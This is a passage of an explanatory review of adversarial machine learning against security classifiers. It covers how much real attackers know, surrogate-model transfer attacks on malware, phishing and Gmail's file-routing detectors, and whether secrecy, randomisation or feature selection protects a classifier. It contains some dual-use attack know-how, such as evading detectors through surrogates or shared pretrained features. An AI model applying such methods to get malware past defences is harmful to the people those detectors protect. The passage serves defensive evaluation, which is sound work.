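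Missing training data can hurt poisoning in a way that doesn't apply to evasion. StingRay's poisoned examples work together with ordinary examples near the target, and Suciu and colleagues suggest that the attack fails if the defender's training set lacks those ordinary examples. As evidence, they report that an attacker with more photographs succeeded less often than one with fewer (62% compared with 69%). With 100 targets per experiment, that difference could easily be due to chance. Xiao and colleagues' attackers were almost as effective with surrogate data, perhaps because they wanted to raise the overall error rate, which depends less on individual examples.

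In the image experiments, by contrast, missing knowledge hurt evasion far more than it hurt StingRay. But the evasion and StingRay experiments used different datasets and networks, and only StingRay's baseline included the randomness of a new training run, so the results can't show which attack depends more on knowing the algorithm or the training data. A fair comparison would run both attacks on one detector with the same restrictions and include a separately trained surrogate with full knowledge as a control.

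## Whether the assumptions match real attackers

Most of the simulated attackers in these experiments know the target's features, collect data much like the defender's, label it correctly and train a surrogate. Many also see none of the target's outputs. Evidence on whether real attackers resemble them comes mainly from attacks that defenders have caught and from surveys of people who build machine-learning systems.

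### Attacks that defenders caught

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for signs that criminals use the methods described in research papers. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held over 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. The search term "evasion" returned two reports, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

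They then examined a security company's detector of phishing pages, which imitate a real company's website to steal passwords. The detector combines several image classifiers and passes pages it can't classify confidently to a human analyst. In July 2022, these included 9,174 pages that imitated the 40 most commonly targeted sites. Two of the researchers looked through screenshots of about 4,600 of them before they had found 100 that might be deliberate attempts to fool the classifiers. Most of the others looked unlike the training data, for example because a company had a new logo.

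The tricks on the 100 pages were simple. The attackers restyled the company's name in its logo on 25 pages, used a blurry logo on 23 and used a cropped one on 20. Other pages left out the name or misspelled words such as "password". Phishers have used such tricks for decades to confuse software that reads text in images. To use them, an attacker would only need to guess that the detector looks for names and logos.

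The researchers could not rule out that some attackers had used gradients, because a page doesn't show how its author designed it. In a 2023 talk on the work, Apruzzese and colleagues gave this answer to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients: "We cannot prove it (yet)."

The sample could also have missed two kinds of attack. It contained only pages that the detector was uncertain about, which excluded any attack that the detector confidently accepted. And the researchers chose the 100 pages by eye, so they could have missed pixel changes too small to see. The study is good evidence that simple tricks are common, but these gaps make it weaker evidence that sophisticated attacks are rare.

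Neither the phishing pages nor the database search shows what the attackers knew about their targets. Nasr and colleagues do describe exactly what they knew when they attacked Gmail's file router, but they were researchers working with Google's permission, and the router's developers gave them the test files. Nasr and colleagues also write that very few real attackers have used gradients to do harm on a production system.

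### What practitioners report

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, anonymously surveyed 271 people who work with AI about how much access outsiders had to their systems. In the survey, 32.8% said that outsiders could submit inputs and see the outputs, but had no access to the model or the training data. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access, and 7.4% let them submit inputs without seeing the outputs. In that last case, an attacker has to rely on transfer.

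These percentages include the quarter of participants who skipped at least one of the relevant questions. Among those who answered all of them, the shares were about 44%, 34% and 10%.

Only 4.1% of respondents reported that outsiders could both obtain the model and submit inputs, as a perfect-knowledge evasion attack requires. A larger share, 34.6%, reported that outsiders could submit inputs, whether or not they could obtain the model. Grosse and colleagues conclude that research often assumes attackers have more access than they do in practice.

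The survey is limited evidence about attackers. It measures the access practitioners knew about, and the researchers acknowledge that the real threat may be greater. Only 13.7% of the participants' companies were in cybersecurity, and the results don't separate malware detectors from other systems, such as medical software. Attackers may also never target a system that outsiders can query.

### Known features

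The assumption that the attacker knows the features is easiest to defend for image classifiers, because anyone can guess that they take pixels as input. But the attacker may not know how the defender crops or resizes the image first. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that an attacker who knows everything about the model but nothing about this preprocessing has limited knowledge of the system.

Nasr and colleagues tested a similar gap on Magika, the Gmail file router, which reads three blocks of 512 bytes from the start, middle and end of a file. They changed the positions and lengths of the blocks without telling the simulated attacker. Attacks from a single surrogate transferred much less often after the change. The attacker reached a success rate above 90% by training many surrogates, each with a different guess about the blocks. It needed fewer surrogates when it sent test files to the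 target and used the outputs to narrow down the guesses.

In malware detection, the argument for assuming that attackers know the defender's features is that researchers publish their features and companies may use similar ones. The 2026 paper *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* still gives the attacker and defender the same features. But Grosse and colleagues note that malware detectors' feature encodings are secret, and some detectors may use the kind of undisclosed reputation score that Suciu and colleagues described.

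The survey asked participants how secret their input encoding was, but the answers clustered around the middle of a 100-point scale, and the researchers judged them too uninformative to analyse. The survey therefore does not show how common such secrecy is.

A spammer can see the words in a message, but these may be only a small part of what the defender measures. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, Facebook also checks whether a script is posting, whether the account is fake and how fast the account acts. Spammers know how their own accounts behave, but not how Facebook turns that behaviour into features.

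The assumption looks weakest for intrusion detectors, which monitor network traffic for signs of a break-in. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks are hard to carry out here because the detectors' features are closely correlated and constrained. Even an attacker who knew the features might be unable to change one without changing several others.

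An evaluator without good evidence of how many of the defender's features real attackers know can test a range of values. *Mitigating Adversarial Gray-Box Attacks Against Phishing Detectors* (2022) describes an attacker who knows a stated percentage of the defender's features, from 0% to 100%. Reporting results at several percentages shows how much the conclusion depends on the attacker's assumed knowledge.

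### Similar data and correct labels

Malware is relatively easy to collect because security companies and researchers share it. The 2026 drift study gives the attacker a random 10% of the defender's training set, which for Windows programs is about 470 malicious and 1,760 harmless files. The study justifies this on the grounds that information about well-known malware and harmless software is semi-public. That makes it plausible that an attacker has similar files, but a random sample of the defender's actual files is a much stronger assumption.

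An attacker can also copy the way a defender collects data. Nasr and colleagues followed the published description of how Magika's developers had gathered their files, and collected 20 million files from VirusTotal and GitHub. A criminal could do the same, although few would have Google's computing power to train a model on them.

Old files are a poorer substitute. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (Maiorca, Biggio and Giacinto, 2019) reports that PDF files were the most dangerous carrier of hidden malware from 2010 to 2014, after which Office documents replaced them. The early PDF experiments therefore modelled an important threat at the time, but an attacker who relied on PDF files from that period today would have a poor picture of current malware.

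Attackers of spam and intrusion detectors have the most trouble getting harmless examples. Everyone receives spam, but few outsiders can read a company's ordinary email or record its normal network traffic. Photographs of everyday objects are easy to find online, but an image classifier used in a factory or hospital may have been trained on pictures that nobody else has.

In the survey, 71.6% of participants said outsiders couldn't access their training data, and 6.6% said it was public. But inaccessible data can still come from public sources. Of the participants who kept their training data private, about 17% had taken more than half of it from public sources, and 47% had taken none. Practitioners at companies with more AI experience tended to use less public data, so their training data may be the hardest for an attacker to imitate.

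The assumption that labels are correct is reasonable for ordinary photographs, because the attacker can look at them. Malware authors know that their own programs are malicious, and scanning services can label other files. Spam is more ambiguous, because people disagree about which advertisements are spam. Network traffic is even harder to label, because a connection that looks harmless may be part of a break-in. In the survey, 37.8% of participants relied on an expert in the field of application, so an attacker without such expertise may label some data differently from the defender.

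### Training a surrogate

The phishing pages suggest that many attackers don't bother with a surrogate. *A No-Defense Defense* makes the same argument about intrusion detection, where it considers simple changes made without any model or queries to be the most practical attack. (Its researchers have an interest in this conclusion, because it supports their case against expensive defences.)

*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) adds that earlier assessments ignored how modern detectors change over time. If the defender retrains after the attacker has built a surrogate, the surrogate copies a model the defender no longer uses.

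A 2021 competition shows how attackers choose between methods. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. The detectors returned a probability for every page submitted, and the contest ranked teams by successful evasions, then by number of queries. Apruzzese and colleagues analysed the four teams that evaded every detector with every page.

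| Final place | Queries | What Apruzzese and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | Two people finished on day 42, using detailed knowledge of HTML |
| 2nd | 343 | Led the contest before the winners finished |
| 3rd | 608 | One person finished on day 12, also relying on expertise |
| 4th | 9,982 | Probably automated, with little human effort |

The winners had planned to copy the detectors, but that would have taken too many queries. The scoring therefore influenced their choice, and a criminal who could query freely might have built the copy. The 42 days also overstate the work, because the winners waited to see how other teams did. Still, the winning attack, which used the fewest queries, probably did not take the least human effort.

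For criminals, the main cost may be building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious common mark, rather than computing the attacks. The head of AI at the security company Sophos said so in a 2022 online discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues quote. If so, an attacker with a surrogate still has most of the work to do.

But a surrogate can sometimes save effort. Nasr and colleagues argue that fooling Gmail's file router was easier than disguising malware from the specialised scanner behind it. To deal with Gmail's other checks, the researchers chose malware that popular antivirus scanners didn't detect and removed the file's extension, because Gmail blocks .exe files and seems to send .pdf files straight to the PDF scanner.

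An attacker whose surrogate copies only the classifier can misjudge the rest of the system. In the drift study, a second model picked out the 500 most unusual of about 6,200 new Windows files for a person to check. Malware succeeded only if the classifier accepted it and it was not among those 500. Against one of the two drift detectors tested, larger changes eventually reduced the attack's success, because they made the malware look unusual. An attacker who didn't know about the human check might change the malware until the surrogate accepted it by a wide margin, which could make the file more likely to be checked.

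### No feedback

Facebook's spam defences, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe them, give an attacker little useful feedback. Four layers check for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, abnormal behaviour and forbidden content. The first layer stops scripts that send many queries in a short time. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer blocked them. Facebook may also respond differently to the same post at different times, by removing it, showing a test for bots or waiting.

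An attacker learns even less from the phishing detector. They would have to subscribe to the company's product, visit their own fake page and wait for it to appear on a blocklist. Intrusion detectors usually send alarms to the network's administrators, although an attacker may notice when a connection stops working.

A defender can also provide feedback without meaning to. Gmail offers no service for testing malware, but Nasr and colleagues sent their modified PDF to another of their own accounts and saw that it arrived. Anyone with two accounts could try this. Malware authors may also be able to install an antivirus product on their own computer or upload files to a scanning service, though results from other companies' scanners may differ from the target's.

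The survey suggests that real systems tend to allow either very few queries or an unlimited number. Grosse and colleagues compared the survey answers with the number of queries that 11 published evasion attacks needed.

| Queries an outsider could make | Survey participants | Published attacks needing that many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
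| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Few participants named a query limit equal to the number most of the attacks needed, although these attacks would also work on systems that allow more queries. Unless the product has a known limit, an evaluator should therefore test attackers with no queries, a few dozen queries and unlimited queries.

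Repeated attempts help an attacker even if the classifier's answers aren't detailed. If each attempt had an independent 35% chance of success, five attempts would give a 1 − 0.65⁵ = 88% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are rarely independent, because a file that fails once is more likely to fail again, and the defender may block the account. But a test that allows only one attempt per file can still underestimate an attacker who keeps trying.

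### Public pretrained models

Many defenders now start from a model that someone else has trained. In the 2023 survey, 48.1% of participants said they trained third-party models further on their own data, while 24.3% used no third-party models. An attacker who can get the same starting model can know much of the target model.

Suppose the target has the form f(x) = w·φ(x), as in Gupta and colleagues' model, but φ, which computes the internal numbers, is public, and the defender trains only the final weights w. An attacker who downloads φ then needs to estimate only w.

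The attacker may not even need to do that. If they can change a forbidden image x into x′ so that φ(x′) equals φ(h) for some harmless image h, then

f(x′) = w·φ(x′) = w·φ(h) = f(h).

The target gives both images the same score whatever its weights are, so the attacker needs neither the training data nor a surrogate of the final classifier. In practice the match will be only approximate, and it gets worse if the defender also retrains φ. The attacker still has to find out which public model the defender used.

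The survey doesn't show how many systems are open to this attack, because participants didn't say whether their third-party models were public or how much they retrained them. The calculation also doesn't apply to detectors like Drebin, whose features come from a fixed list rather than a pretrained network. For image classifiers, an evaluator should include at least one surrogate that starts from the same public model as the target. Poisoners could benefit too, since they don't need access to the defender's data to tamper with a popular public model.

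### Too generous or too strict

Critics who think researchers assume too much in the attacker's favour can cite the shared datasets that *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* objects to, and the choice of targets. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or defences against them, that four leading security conferences accepted between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63% ran experiments on images, only 5% considered malware, phishing or intrusion detection, and only 20% tested a real machine-learning system.

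One reply is that generous assumptions about an attacker's knowledge are sometimes accurate. The parameters of Gmail's file router were public until Google changed the model. Apruzzese and colleagues also cite a 2021 study in which 41% of the mobile apps that used machine learning didn't protect their models at all. They accept perfect-knowledge tests as appropriate for research, but add that companies have limited budgets and reasonably deal with common threats first.

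Other critics think the assumptions underestimate attackers. *Facebook Immune System*, an older account of the site's defences by Stein, Chen and Mangla, describes spammers as well funded, with skilled full-time workers, stolen accounts and worldwide networks of infected computers. Such a group could buy the product, hire a former employee or keep trying for months. The survey's 4.1% figure for perfect-knowledge evasion covers only access by outsiders, although employees and clients may have more access.

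These possibilities belong in the evaluation, but testing them separately is more informative, because giving them all to one attacker recreates perfect knowledge. Apruzzese and colleagues also warn against the opposite, an attacker who knows almost nothing but uses a very sophisticated method. A real attacker is unlikely to train 500 surrogates if a blurred logo would achieve the same result.

### Choosing scenarios

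Apruzzese and colleagues recommend weighing the attacker's likely benefit against the cost before simulating an attack. An evaluator can apply the same comparison to assumptions about the attacker's knowledge.

1. List every component that a malicious input must pass, including fixed rules, account checks and human reviewers.
2. For each piece of knowledge the attacker might have, name a source, such as a paper, a public model, a product subscription or an employee.
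3. Estimate the cost of getting it, counting money, working time, computing, queries and the risk of getting caught.
4. Record the evidence that an attacker could get it. A successful trial by the evaluator counts for more than an argument that it seems possible.
5. Group pieces of knowledge that a single attacker could plausibly have together, and test each group as a separate scenario.
6. Run the simplest available attack as a comparison in every scenario.

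The hypothetical Android detector from the attacker statement is a linear classifier that uses permissions, programming calls and two secret scores. The evaluator's notes on it might look like this.

| Knowledge | Source | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training apps and labels | Public collection | A download | The company named the collection in a talk |
| Permissions and calls | Published description of Drebin | A few weeks of programming | Abaid and colleagues rebuilt Drebin's extractor this way |
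| Linear classifier | The same talk | Almost nothing | The slides are online |
| Verdicts on modified apps | A subscription and a test phone | The fee and a few minutes per app | The evaluator tried it |
| The two secret scores | An employee | A bribe and the risk of prosecution | Twelve employees can read the code, but there is no known leak |

The first three rows describe an outsider who relies on transfer. With the fourth added, they describe a paying customer, whom the original statement excluded by assuming no feedback. The fifth describes an insider, who could probably also copy the trained parameters, so a perfect-knowledge test would cover that case.

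Suppose that adding ten features to malware gets 5% of it past the detector when the features are chosen at random, 30% when the outsider chooses them and 75% when the customer does. The company should then look first at what customers can learn from its product, because a subscription is cheap and makes the attack much more successful. It should also repeat the exercise whenever it retrains the detector, publishes details of it or switches to a public pretrained model, since each step changes what an attacker can find out.

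## Whether secrecy protects a classifier

Attackers who know less about a classifier usually do worse, so a defender may want to keep its details secret. The evidence is strongest for hiding features. StingRay's success on Drebin fell sharply when the attacker didn't know all the features, and the 2026 attacks on Android detectors were also weaker when the attacker had the wrong ones. Hiding the training data looks less useful, because attackers with similar data often did nearly as well as those with the original.

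### Security through obscurity

Many security engineers distrust security through obscurity, the practice of protecting a system by hiding how it works. The objection goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military communication system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Cryptographers follow his principle by publishing their algorithms and keeping only the key secret.

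Biggio and colleagues apply the principle to classifiers in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*. A classifier may look more secure if the simulated attacker doesn't know its features or algorithm, but that security lasts only as long as the defender can keep them secret, which may not be practical. They warn that relying on unjustified secrets can cause unforeseen, catastrophic vulnerabilities. They advise designing classifiers to be secure from the start, using secrecy only as a complement, and justifying every secret. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2018) also concludes that keeping a design secret adds little security.

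Defenders of secrecy reply that it can make attacks harder even if it guarantees nothing. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) is compatible with this view. It criticises relying mainly on obscurity, which can create a false sense of security, but distinguishes this from using obscurity as one measure among many. It also points out that favouring openness doesn't mean publishing every detail.

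The case for secrecy is stronger for classifiers than for codes. A cryptographer can choose an algorithm that withstands attackers who know everything except the key. A defender usually has no such option, because attackers with perfect knowledge defeat most of the classifiers that researchers test. If every available detector fails once its details are public, secrecy may be worthwhile because it forces attackers to spend another month on research. But it also makes it harder for outside researchers to find weaknesses before criminals do.

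### Secrets a defender can replace

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives two conditions for a reasonable secret. The defender must be able to replace it easily after a leak, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to extract any information about it. The table applies these conditions to a malware detector.

| Secret | Replacing it | Recovering it |
|---|---|---|
| Feature list | Slow: the defender needs a new extractor and must retrain | Attackers can guess from published detectors |
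| Training data | Slow: the defender must collect and label new files | Attackers may not need it if they have similar files |
| Random choice of features for a model | Quick: the defender draws again and retrains | Queries may reveal it while the model stays in use |
| Random choice of model for each file | Automatic: it changes with every file | Attackers can't predict it, but can keep trying |

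By this standard, a random choice is a better secret than a feature list. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) proposes a defence that follows cryptographic practice more closely. It assumes an attacker who knows the system's architecture and training data and can see its output for every input, but doesn't know the defence's secret key.

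*A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) suggests hiding how much each feature matters instead of hiding the features themselves. It argues that this doesn't directly violate Kerckhoffs's principle, because the defender only misleads the attacker about which features are important. This argument isn't very convincing, since an attacker who learned each feature's real importance could use that information. The method is meant to keep attackers uncertain and doesn't directly help against the start of an evasion attack.

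Changing the secret regularly doesn't always protect a classifier either. Rashid and Such found that attackers could often evade Android and Windows malware detectors that switch between configurations. They also showed how an attacker might discover important settings of these defences and how the detectors produced their predictions.

### Alternating between feature subsets

Abaid and colleagues recommended that defenders retrain on random subsets of features. Colbaugh, Glass and Bauer (2012), in *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics*, had already tried a version of this on a spam filter. Their data was 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate emails, with about 250,000 word frequencies compressed into 20 features. They drew two random subsets of ten features, trained a linear classifier on each, and switched between the classifiers at random. Two such subsets share five features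 on average.

| Spam filter | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier with all 20 features | 98.4% | 66.1% |
| Two classifiers with 10 features each, alternating at random | 96.2% | 86.8% |

The alternating filter lost 2.2 points of accuracy without an attack and was 20.7 points more accurate under attack.

The attacker adapted to the randomisation. Colbaugh and colleagues calculated one attack against the full classifier and another against the alternating pair. The attacker therefore knew both classifiers in the pair, but not which one would classify the next email. This makes the result more convincing than a test in which the attacker doesn't know about the defence.

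The attack was quite simple, though. It added the same change to every email's features, with a penalty for large changes, whereas a real spammer could adapt each message separately. The researchers also changed the compressed features rather than writing actual emails, and they describe the experiment as preliminary.

#### Averaging instead of alternating

A short calculation suggests that the random switching may have contributed little to the improvement. Suppose two linear classifiers use entirely different features, and their weight vectors u and v both have length L. An attacker who can make a change of length e, and wants to fool both, does best with

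δ = −e(u + v)/|u + v|,

which lowers each score by eL/√2, or about 0.71eL. A filter that always averaged the two scores would have the weights (u + v)/2. The best attack of the same size would lower its score by eL/√2 as well.

So if an email starts with the same score on both classifiers, fooling both takes exactly as large a change as fooling their average. But when the filter alternates between them, the attacker can also make a smaller change that fools only one. With L = 5 and a starting score of 4, fooling one classifier takes a change of length 0.8, while fooling both takes 1.13. An email that fools only one gets through half the time. If the spammer sends five copies and the filter chooses a classifier independently for each, the chance that at least one arrives is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.

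The 2012 experiment didn't include an averaging filter or repeated attempts, so its results can't separate the effect of randomness from that of using two models. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) reports that randomness can make a defence more vulnerable to an attacker who keeps trying, and that defences often remain just as robust without it. It recommends avoiding randomness whenever possible.

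### Random forests with a changing set of trees

*Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks* (Yang and Chen, 2018) applied a similar idea to random forests. An ordinary forest already trains each tree on a random sample of the data and considers a random subset of features at each split. But when Yang and Chen trained 100 trees on a spam dataset with 57 features, nine features appeared in at least 80 of the trees. An attacker who changes those nine can affect most of the votes.

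Their method has two parts. During training, it gives less weight to features that an attacker could easily exploit. To measure how exploitable a feature is, it looks at the difference in the share of malicious examples between the two branches of a split, multiplied by the share of the training data that reaches the split. For example, if half the emails reach a split and the branches are 90% and 10% spam, the result is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The method takes the highest value for the feature in each tree and averages over the forest to get d. The feature's weight is then

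exp(−rd/c),

where c is the cost of changing the feature and r sets how strongly the method favours robustness over accuracy. With r = 1.5 and c = 1, a feature with d = 0.53 gets a weight of 0.45, and one with d = 0.01 gets 0.98.

In the second part, the method groups the trees so that trees in different groups share few features. For each new input, it picks a few trees at random from every group.

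Yang and Chen simulated one attacker with incomplete knowledge and one with complete knowledge. The first took 50 malicious examples and, in each, replaced one feature value after another with the average for harmless examples until the classifier accepted it. This attacker then ranked the features using the changes that finally worked. The second attacker had the trees and could practise on all the malicious test examples, including those used in the final attack.

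| Test | Ordinary forest | Randomised forest |
|---|---|---|
| Spam, up to 4 features changed | 64% evade | 35% evade |
| Network intrusions, up to 3 features changed | 95% evade | 55% evade |
| Spam, average changes needed, incomplete knowledge | 4.1 | 8.9 |
| Intrusions, average changes needed, incomplete knowledge | 2.8 | 4.0 |

Complete knowledge increased the attacker's success against every method. But the attacker only ranked features by trial and error and never used the structure of the trees to calculate a better attack, so the test may overstate how well the defence would work if its details leaked.

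Without an attack, the randomised forest detected nearly as many malicious examples as the ordinary one. The researchers report only that false-positive rates stayed below 10%, which is a loose limit for a spam filter.

Most of the gain on the intrusion data seems to have come from the training step, since a version that reweighted features but always used every tree required about as many changes as the full method. On the spam data, picking trees at random helped further.

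Spreading decisions over more features can also protect a forest without secrecy. A feature's count is the number of trees in which it lies on a path that ends in "malicious". If no k features have counts that add up to more than t, changing k features can flip at most t malicious votes. Suppose a forest has 51 trees and each feature lies on such a path in at most four of them. Changing three features flips at most 12 malicious votes, so a file that starts with 38 keeps at least 26, a majority, and the forest still flags it. This holds even if the attacker has a copy of every tree.

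### Choosing features that are harder to exploit

Defenders often reduce the number of features to save computing time, which can make evasion easier because fewer features decide each case. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, developed a way to choose a subset that avoids this problem. Their method maximises

G + λS,

where G is the classifier's accuracy without an attack, S is the average number of changes needed to evade it, and λ is the importance of S. The method adds or removes one feature at a time and simulates attacks at every step.

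For a spam filter, the researchers chose subsets of a 500-word vocabulary and trained a linear SVM on 2,500 emails. They tested one attacker with perfect knowledge and another who knew the chosen words but trained a surrogate classifier on 500 emails. Both could change up to 20 words per message. When setting λ, the researchers allowed the share of spam detected without an attack to fall by at most one percentage point, measured with the filter blocking 1% of legitimate mail.

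The new method detected significantly more spam than ordinary feature selection against every attacker tested. Without an attack, the difference wasn't statistically significant. But even the attacker with only 500 emails could evade a filter almost every time by changing up to 20 words. Hiding the training data would therefore have given little protection against an attacker who knew which words the filter used. The experiment didn't test an attacker who had to guess those words.

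The researchers repeated the test on PDF malware with an RBF SVM, subsets of a 114-keyword set and up to 50 added keywords. The new method usually did better on average, but few of the differences were significant when the attacker had perfect knowledge. When the attacker had limited knowledge, most were significant for the three smaller subsets, of 23, 46 and 68 keywords.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a shortcut for estimating security, which measures how even a linear classifier's weights are. Across 200 classifiers, this measure had almost no correlation with the number of changes needed to evade each one. They suggest that the shortcut fails because it doesn't take the data into account, so a defender probably has to simulate the attacks.

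### A game about transparency

A defender can also hide whether a model has any special protection. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) uses game theory to estimate how much this secrecy helps the defender.

The players are an attacker and a defender. The defender deploys either an ordinary image classifier or a defended one, modified to resist attacks. The attacker chooses an ordinary or defended surrogate. The attacker's payoff is the percentage of attacked images that the defender's classifier misclassifies, which the defender wants to minimize.

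If the defender keeps the choice secret, the players choose at the same time. The researchers look for a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy. If the defender is transparent, the attacker sees the defender's choice before choosing a surrogate.

To estimate the payoffs, Fenaux and colleagues ran nine attacks using 181 classifiers, 18 as surrogates and the rest as targets. The attacker generally did better when the surrogate matched the target, with both defended or both ordinary. On CIFAR-10, attacks on defended targets raised the error rate by 9.0 percentage points with a typical defended surrogate and 2.5 points with ordinary surrogates. Against ordinary targets, the increases were 20.9 points with the defended surrogate and 71.4 points with the ordinary ones.

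That last result differs from Awad and colleagues' finding that adversarially trained surrogates worked better even against ordinary targets. Their surrogates had only mild adversarial training, which may explain the difference.

The table gives the payoffs for one attack, VNI-FGSM, on ImageNet.

| Attacker's surrogate | Ordinary target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.16% | 30.01% |
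| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

A defender who reveals which model they use should use the defended one. The attacker then uses a defended surrogate, and the error rate is 36.41%. A defender who keeps the choice secret can instead use the ordinary model with probability q and the defended model otherwise. The expected error rate is then 58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) if the attacker uses an ordinary surrogate and 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q) if they use a defended one. Both rates are 36.07% when q is 21.53%, so secrecy lowers the error rate by 0.34 points.

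Transparency made the defender worse off in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best of the nine attacks, transparency did not hurt the defender on CIFAR-10 and left it 0.18 points worse off on ImageNet. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that even revealing whether a model is defended can sometimes harm its security.

#### What the defender has to hide

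Transparency puts the defender at a disadvantage in this game because a transparent defender must commit to one type of model, while a secretive defender can mix them. If the defender announced that it would send a randomly chosen 21.53% of images to the ordinary model, the attacker would know the exact policy and still cause an error rate of 36.07% with either surrogate. The defender only has to hide which model will handle the next image, much as a cryptographer hides a key.

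The payoffs also include errors that the models make without an attack. On ImageNet, the ordinary models misclassified 24.22% of unmodified images and the defended ones 28.34%. If we subtract these errors from the VNI-FGSM payoffs, the defended model is better against both surrogates. With an ordinary surrogate, the attack adds 1.67 points to the defended model's error and 33.94 to the ordinary model's. With a defended surrogate, it adds 8.07 and 10.62. The defender then has no reason to mix models or hide the choice. For AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, which had the largest cost of transparency, subtracting these errors reduces that cost from 1.04 points to 0.27. Defenders also care about errors made without an attack, but much of the apparent security benefit in these two cases comes from the ordinary models' higher accuracy on unmodified images.

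### Testing a secrecy defence

An evaluator can measure how much of a defence depends on its secret by revealing the secret to the simulated attacker.

1. Write down what is secret, who knows it and how long the defender would need to replace it.
2. Attack the detector without the defence, to get a baseline.
3. Add the defence and repeat the attack. The attacker should know how the defence works but not the secret.
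4. Reveal the secret and let the attacker build a new surrogate and a new attack. Reusing the files from step 3 would only test an attacker who ignores the leak.
5. If outsiders can query the detector, measure how many queries they need to recover the secret.
6. If the defence makes random choices, let the attacker submit each file several times. Repeat the test with the random choices fixed, to see whether they help at all.
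7. Compare ordinary detection rates with and without the defence, at the same false-positive rate.

Suppose 70% of malware evades the original detector, 30% evades it once the defence is added, and 55% evades the defended detector after the attacker learns the secret and adapts. The defence reduces evasion by 40 percentage points before the leak and 15 afterwards, so 25 points of protection depend on secrecy. If evasion rose to 80% after the leak, the defended detector would be weaker than the original, which could happen if the secret was a small set of features.

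The attacker in step 3 should also leave a safety margin. Otherwise, the secret may appear to protect the classifier only because the attack stopped too early. For example, an attacker who adds twenty comments to be safe evades the toy PDF detector without learning that it uses a secret reputation score.

A secret is also worth more if the defender can replace it quickly. If the secret in the 30% and 55% example leaks once a year, the average evasion rate over the year is 42.5% when the defender takes six months to replace it and about 30.5% when the defender takes a week. These averages assume that the defender notices the leak immediately, but an attacker who has learned the secret has good reason to hide the leak.
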